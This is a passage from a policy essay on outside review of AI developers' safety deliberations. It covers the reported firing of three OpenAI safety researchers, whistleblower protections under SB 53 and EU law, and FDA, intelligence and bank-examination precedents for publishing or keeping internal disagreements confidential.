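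A review can make an employee who objected more likely to be punished. If a report on Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, describes the unfinished hacking attempts, the head of safety will know who complained about them. An employer may also object to an employee's contact with a reviewer, whatever the employee wrote or said. Three researchers say this happened at OpenAI.

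### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around October 1, 2026. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's safety case program.

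Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the letter.

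Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email inbox, which she had been given for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. According to the letter, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished dissent. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote on October 9, in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations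 went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found that the company did not publicly link the dismissals to METR.

A rumor also circulated that the researchers had shared a board-level memo. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised the claim with them and that they believed it was based on a mistaken assumption. They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the news outlet The Information.

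Outsiders still do not know what information the company thinks the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A developer has good reason to protect that kind of information, especially after a summer of security incidents. METR, which could confirm or dispute part of Korbak's account, declined to comment to NPR.

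Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI seldom enforced against anyone else. To find out, a reviewer would need to know how the company had treated other employees who shared similar material or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. The company's explanation would look weaker if it had only warned those employees, and the researchers' suspicion would look weaker if it had dismissed them too.

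Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo criticizing the company's security before he lost his job there in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He says the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo, but OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The claim is plausible, and they were well placed to hear from those colleagues, but they were also contesting their dismissals. Nobody has published a survey or a count of objections before and after October that would test the claim.

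Even a justified dismissal can frighten employees into silence if they don't know what conduct led to it. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, staff had to guess what the company allowed. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for not publishing details about former employees, but it could have explained the rule to current staff without naming anyone.

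The case is more informative about contact with reviewers than about recorded dissent, since no public account attributes a dismissal to a written objection to a deployment decision. Staff had been willing to disagree in public before, when 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for slower AI development. If far fewer people signed a similar petition now, that would be some evidence of a chilling effect, although the July petition followed an alarming incident that may have made people unusually eager to sign.

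OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Apollo Research later described terms under which its assessors must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with an employee the company has not approved. Employees also need to know what happens to someone who breaks such a rule by mistake.

### Limiting how others can use a report

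In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

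A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone the person for more information. They then return the strip and remove or blur details, such as dates, that could identify the person. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and meets other conditions, such as having no violation on record from the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

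NASA has received more than two million reports, and the rate has grown from a few hundred a month to roughly 8,000. Many people will evidently report mistakes if they trust the recipient and expect lenient treatment. The volume is weaker evidence that the reports are candid, because someone who wants the penalty waived has a reason to file even a guarded account. It also doesn't show how many hazards go unreported.

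This leniency means the FAA gives up some penalties it could otherwise impose. And once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the report's author new questions.

The system would not fully protect Larkfield's engineer, who had criticized a manager's ruling and needed protection from the employer. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closer. It lets US hospitals send confidential accounts of errors and near misses to patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. Lawyers for injured patients generally cannot obtain these accounts, and a hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

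There is little evidence on whether the law made staff report more. The US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients from October 2008, shortly before the law's detailed rules took effect. Staff often had not recognized the events as reportable, a problem that legal protection alone would not solve. The same office found that 59% of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organization by 2019, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. These figures don't measure how many events staff still failed to report.

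Confidentiality can also deprive injured patients of evidence. The act limits this problem by not protecting medical records or other documents that exist separately. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the act to withhold incident records that state law required them to keep.

A similar law for AI could protect the account an employee gives a reviewer but leave the original objection available to courts. If it protected the original too, Larkfield could hide the engineer's warning from people its model had harmed simply by sending the warning to a reviewer.

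### Whistleblower law in late 2026

*California SB 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a danger, if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's rules on AI safety, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

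The law would probably cover the engineer's job at Larkfield, but the objection might not qualify for protection. Complaining that a test was too short is far from alleging a catastrophe. The engineer would have a stronger claim if they wrote that Larkfield had misapplied its own threshold, because the law penalizes large developers that do not follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who objects tactfully may therefore get less protection than one who accuses the company of breaking the law.

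The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A contracted reviewer is not on that list, even one the developer invited in. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law to the government or to the right people inside their company, but it does not cover reports to private reviewers either.

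In a post on X quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A law that covered every such organization would let employees give trade secrets to almost anyone. Lawmakers could avoid most of that risk by covering only reviewers who have a contract with the developer and a duty of confidentiality.

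Reviewers who report a danger themselves have little protection. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) points out that SB 53 leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. Luskin also criticizes the law's high bar for catastrophic risk and its lack of clear provisions on damages and back pay.

An employee who qualifies for protection has a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a punishment while the case continues must consider its chilling effect on other covered employees.

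SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but must have reasonable cause for that belief to be covered by the ban on retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel and have no protection under SB 53 if a manager worked out who they were. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the employee reports it has reviewed, which should give outsiders their first official figures.

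The EU's protection is broader in some respects. From August 2, 2026, its AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors and people who work for them, so it could protect a reviewer who reports a violation to the authorities. It also lets a company hire an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A reviewer hired to run that channel could receive protected reports, but it is unclear whether one hired only to examine a model could. Employees in San Francisco probably could not rely on these rules.

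US Senator Chuck Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The act would help reviewers who report dangers to the government more than employees who confide in reviewers.

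### What a reviewer can do

The law rarely protects what an employee tells a reviewer, so the contract between the reviewer and the developer should. Before anyone talks, both sides should agree in writing which staff may speak to the reviewer, what they may share, and whom to ask when they are unsure whether they can share something. The developer should promise not to punish good-faith contact under these rules and to correct honest mistakes without firing anyone. If it disciplines someone over such contact, it should give the reasons in writing, and a board member outside that person's chain of command should review the decision.

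The reviewer should interview everyone on the relevant team where possible. If Larkfield's reviewer speaks only to the engineer, anyone who sees the calendar entry can identify the source of the finding, whereas half-hour interviews with all eight testers would reveal very little.

In the report, the reviewer should use roles instead of names and combine similar comments. "Several technical staff doubted the time limit" is safer than a quotation with recognizable wording. The reviewer should also be careful with numbers, because a statement that all eight testers objected identifies each of them without naming anyone.

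An objector's expertise affects how much weight the objection deserves, so readers can't judge an objection as well when a report is vague about its source. The reviewer can privately check the person's experience and past objections, then report only that the objector had relevant expertise. Often the report can leave the objector out and cite other evidence, such as Larkfield's test logs.

Anonymity may still fail in a small team. Only one engineer at Larkfield wrote to the head of safety after reading the minutes, so the head of safety would recognize the objection even if the report changed "engineer" to "employee". The reviewer should tell the engineer this before using the objection, show them the proposed wording and ask whether they accept the risk. If the engineer refuses and no other record supports the finding, the reviewer may have to leave it out of the published report. Including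 it in a confidential version for the board could also expose the engineer, because the directors could ask the head of safety about it.

The reviewer should also find out what later happened to people who objected. Suppose 12 of Larkfield's 200 employees filed objections, and 3 of them (25%) left within a year, compared with 19 of the other 188 (10%). If objecting made no difference to who left, at least three of the 22 people who left would still be objectors about 13% of the time. So the figures justify a closer look but don't prove retaliation. The reviewer should compare the objectors' pay, promotions and assignments with those of similar colleagues, and ask those who left why they did. Because an employer can wait to retaliate until the reviewer has gone, the contract should provide for another check a year after the review ends.

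## Choosing between reviewer-only access and publication

A reviewer who reads a developer's deliberation records usually has to keep them secret. Depending on the contract, the public might get one sentence, a summary or the records themselves, immediately or years later. The choice affects how freely staff write and whether anyone can judge the reviewer's work.

### Five ways to share the records

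No study has compared these regimes at AI developers, so the entries in the table are judgments.

| Regime | Who can check the reviewer | Cost to candor | Legal exposure | Risk of leaking hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nobody, since there is no reviewer | None added | None added, though courts can still demand records | None added |
| Inspection on site, without copies | A second team, if the developer lets one in | Small for most staff, larger for those who fear their managers | Possible waiver of privilege; opponents may demand the reviewer's notes | Low |
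| Confidential access and a public conclusion | The reviewer's colleagues, the developer's board and perhaps a regulator | Similar, plus some worry about leaks | Opponents may also demand the reviewer's copies | Moderate, because someone could steal the copies |
| Delayed release | Everyone, after the delay | Moderate, depending on the delay and whether names appear | High if people can still sue when the records come out | Low for details that go out of date, high for the rest |
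| Prompt publication | Everyone, immediately | Probably the highest | Highest | Highest, unless someone removes the details first |

Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. But someone suing the developer can usually demand relevant records that aren't privileged, whether or not it has shared them. For those records, the main risk added by sharing is that a reviewer's report will show opponents what to ask for.

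A ban on taking copies off site might persuade a developer to show more. But a reviewer without copies can't reread a memo when a later interview contradicts it, and has only notes if the developer disputes a finding. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer with too much control over those notes could undermine the reviewer's independence.

The right publication delay depends on the subject. The Federal Reserve's five-year wait before releasing meeting transcripts works for debates about interest rates, but an AI developer will probably have replaced a model several times by then.

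### Prompt publication: the FDA and Elevidys

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must publish much of its internal debate about the new drugs it approves. Title 21 of the U.S. Code (*Food and Drugs*) requires the file on an approval to include a summary of disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. The FDA must post this summary within 48 hours of approval, unless it needs redaction, and the full file within 30 days if the drug's active ingredient is new. The published file names employees only with their consent and excludes trade secrets. Neither the author of a scientific review nor a manager may alter it once it is final.

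In 2024 the FDA's files revealed a sharp conflict over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The agency had provisionally approved it a year earlier for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. The manufacturer, Sarepta, was already running a trial with 125 boys, and it asked for a much broader approval once it had the one-year results. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved only 0.65 points more than boys given a placebo. If the therapy did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

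In *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, Singer and Wang (2024) recommended against approval. Sarepta had pointed to better results on other measures, such as getting up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster. The reviewers objected that the company had not decided in advance how to adjust for testing so many outcomes, so nobody could reliably tell a real effect from luck.

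Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, overruled them. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he accepted that the trial had missed its main goal but found the other results "compelling". He noted that the FDA had approved two other Duchenne drugs based on similar measures, and argued that patients could decline irreversibly while waiting for something better. He granted full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and provisional approval for those who could not, although Sarepta had submitted data on only eight patients in that group. Singer and Wang noted in their review that Marks was overriding their team in a memo the team had not reviewed.

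The FDA published both documents even though the 30-day deadline applies to first approvals and this decision extended an existing one. BioPharma Dive reported that the agency had also published Marks's reasons for overruling staff in 2023, one day after the first approval.

Outsiders could therefore check both sides. In *Failed Trials, Yet Full FDA Approval*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Abrams, Ramachandran and Steinbrook used the files to show that two supervisors had also objected in writing. They also challenged a correlation between the amount of the therapy's protein in boys' muscles and how quickly the boys got up from the floor, because it was not statistically significant. Marks had cited this correlation in his memo's summary but reported "no clear correlation" for the same measure in his account of the data. Abrams and colleagues described the correlation as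 largely the basis for his decision, but readers of the memo can see that this was an overstatement, because he relied on several other results.

Publication did not reverse the approval. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said critics had a "very simplistic view of clinical evidence". In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most prominent safety warning, after patients who could not walk died of liver failure. The deaths do not show that Singer and Wang had predicted the danger, because they had found the safety data acceptable for such a serious disease and objected mainly that Sarepta had not shown the therapy worked. But they had also concluded that the therapy's risks outweighed its unconfirmed benefit.

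FDA staff have still recorded disagreements under the duty to publish, which Congress created in 2007. MacGregor and colleagues found disagreements in 42 drug files, all from later years. But nobody knows how many more objections staff would have written if the files were private, and the FDA's civil servants generally have more job protection than a company's engineers.

### A misleading summary: the 2002 Iraq estimate

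In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that included several dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a comprehensive effort to build nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which employed leading experts on uranium centrifuges, thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for centrifuges. The Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

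The government released a shorter public version the same month. It left out the State Department's broader doubts about the nuclear program and the Air Force's view of the drones. It included the view of "some" specialists that the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name the Energy Department among them. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing qualifications had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

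Members of Congress could read the full estimate in secure rooms before they voted to authorize war. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. Confidential access achieves little if the people who have it don't use it, though a reviewer under contract to read a file should be more likely to read it than a senator.

The White House released the main judgments of the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, including dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion and too late to inform Congress's October 2002 vote to authorize the war. Even full publication that October would have left a major error unchallenged, because no agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

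A reviewer's public summary of an AI release could mislead in the same way if it mentioned that staff wanted longer tests but left out that they disputed a threshold ruling.

### Confidential reports: bank examinations

US bank examiners read internal records, question managers and rate each bank from 1 to 5. They give their report and the rating to the bank, which generally may not publish them. Depositors can read the bank's accounts, but can't find out what problems the examiners found or whether they required the bank to fix them.

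This secrecy can hide weak supervision, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. After the bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with many of the confidential documents. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they identified. Outsiders could not have made that criticism while the bank was open.

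Keeping bank ratings secret makes sense because a poor rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and destroy a bank that might have recovered. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day after it announced losses. An AI developer could lose customers and investors over a critical report, but it has no depositors who can withdraw billions of dollars on demand.

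Examiners have some oversight, since inspectors general can read the confidential files and must review bank failures that cost the deposit insurance fund large sums. But the public mostly sees the files of banks that failed. Other banks may have had just as many warnings and survived, so published files alone are a poor guide to how often examiners are wrong.

### The arguments for publication and confidentiality

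The main argument for publication is that a confidential reviewer can make mistakes or yield to pressure without anyone noticing. In the Elevidys case, readers found weaknesses in the official's reasoning and could also correct the critics. If several developers published their records, researchers could compare how companies answer the same kind of objection, which a reviewer bound to confidentiality at one company could not do.

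Defenders of confidentiality can reply that drug approvals are an unusually easy case. Publishing a dispute about a movement scale doesn't help anyone hurt people, whereas an engineer's account of how a model nearly broke into a network might help an attacker. The FDA is also a public agency, and even its files omit trade secrets. These points support removing dangerous details more than hiding the dispute. Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, could disclose that its staff disagreed about a time limit without describing any attack.

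The best argument for confidentiality is that reviewers will learn more. A developer that knows its memos will stay private may show all of them, and its staff may speak more freely. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, so people cannot judge from transparency alone how far to trust a developer. Readers without the expertise to interpret the records might treat every overruled objection as a scandal, and managers would then have a reason to discourage objections.

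Supporters of publication can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners had excellent access and knew about many of the problems but did not get them fixed in time. Outside pressure might have made the examiners act sooner, though it might also have started the bank run sooner. AI developers don't face that danger, so keeping a reviewer's warnings secret is harder to justify than keeping the underlying documents secret.

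These arguments apply to different parts of the record. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a dispute exists, what it is about and whether anyone resolved it, but a weaker interest in reading the messages in which colleagues argued. Publishing those messages would also create most of the legal risk and most of the harm to candor.

### A middle course at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield lets a reviewer read everything relevant to its March 20 release except legal advice. Its staff recorded seven objections. The reviewer asks each objector in private whether the company's answer settled the matter. Four say yes and three say no.

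On April 3 the reviewer publishes a report that includes this statement:

> Staff recorded seven objections, and three remain unresolved. One is to the ruling that the model is below the hacking threshold, and the other two are about how quickly Larkfield would detect misuse. Larkfield removed two passages from this report. The first describes a method of attack, and our conclusions do not depend on it. The second describes the test networks, and without it readers cannot fully assess our view of the threshold dispute.

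Eighteen months after the release, Larkfield publishes the threshold determination, all seven objections with their answers, and the relevant minutes. It replaces names with roles and withholds legal advice, trade secrets and any method of attack that still works.

A hospital that had seen only Larkfield's safety case would know that the model broke into four of twelve practice networks within eight hours. With the reviewer's statement, the hospital would also know that someone inside the company disputes the ruling based on that result. It could then ask Larkfield for an explanation or wait for the promised rerun before using the model. Eighteen months later, outsiders could check whether the reviewer had described the objections fairly, and expecting that check gives the reviewer a reason to be careful from the start.

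The reviewer can reveal the disagreement without taking a side. The reviewer might report that the engineer's reading of the threshold is better but that the model is still unlikely to cause serious harm. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, Larkfield would also have to publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects any others.

The eighteen-month delay is a compromise. After six months, attackers might still be able to use some of the details, and staff might still be working on closely related decisions. After five years, Larkfield would probably have retired the model, and many of the people responsible might have left.

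### Where the middle course fails

Managers will want to reduce any number the reviewer publishes. They might merge several objections into one, press staff to withdraw them, or call the engineer's objection resolved because Larkfield has promised a rerun. The reviewer should therefore count the objections itself and treat each one as unresolved until the objector agrees that it is resolved. Since a low count may only reflect fear, the reviewer should also publish how many people it interviewed and whether they felt free to disagree.

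Contract terms can also defeat the arrangement. Under an attestation rule like Apollo's at OpenAI, Larkfield could block a finding that rested only on what employees told the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but Larkfield could use it after learning of the three unresolved objections, and readers might be reassured merely because a review took place.

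A reviewer who depends on the developer for future access is a more serious problem, because readers rely on that reviewer to judge the redactions. Suppose that in 100 reviews, redactions affect the conclusion 20 times. An independent reviewer admits this in 18 of the 20 cases, while a dependent one admits it in only 8. Both correctly report that the redactions do not matter in the other 80. The independent reviewer's assurance that redactions do not matter is then wrong about 2% of the time (2 out of 82). The same assurance from the dependent reviewer is wrong about 13% of the time (12 out of 92).

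The numbers are invented, but METR has acknowledged a similar pressure in its work at OpenAI. Releasing the records later only partly corrects this pressure, because some redactions may be permanent and a reviewer may care more about having access next month than about being embarrassed in eighteen months.

Larkfield could reduce the dependence by signing a contract for several reviews that it cannot cancel over an unfavorable finding. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for friendly auditors, and urge work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. If that nonprofit could read the unredacted file, it could check a sample of the reviewer's claims about redactions without waiting for publication. Replacing reviewers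 regularly would also help, but few organizations have the expertise, and a new reviewer might be just as eager to be invited back.

Larkfield might also refuse to publish the fuller record on the agreed date, especially if someone has sued it by then. A third party could hold a sealed copy with instructions to release it on that date. That would make the promise much harder to break, but would create another copy for thieves to steal or courts to demand. Or the third party could hold only hashes of the files. Larkfield could then still refuse to publish the files, but it could not change them without detection.

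If the reviewer finds an unresolved objection about an imminent danger, the contract should let them take it straight to Larkfield's board without waiting for either report, and to a government body if the board does not act. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation for exceptional cases but expect it to be hard to arrange while reviews are voluntary.
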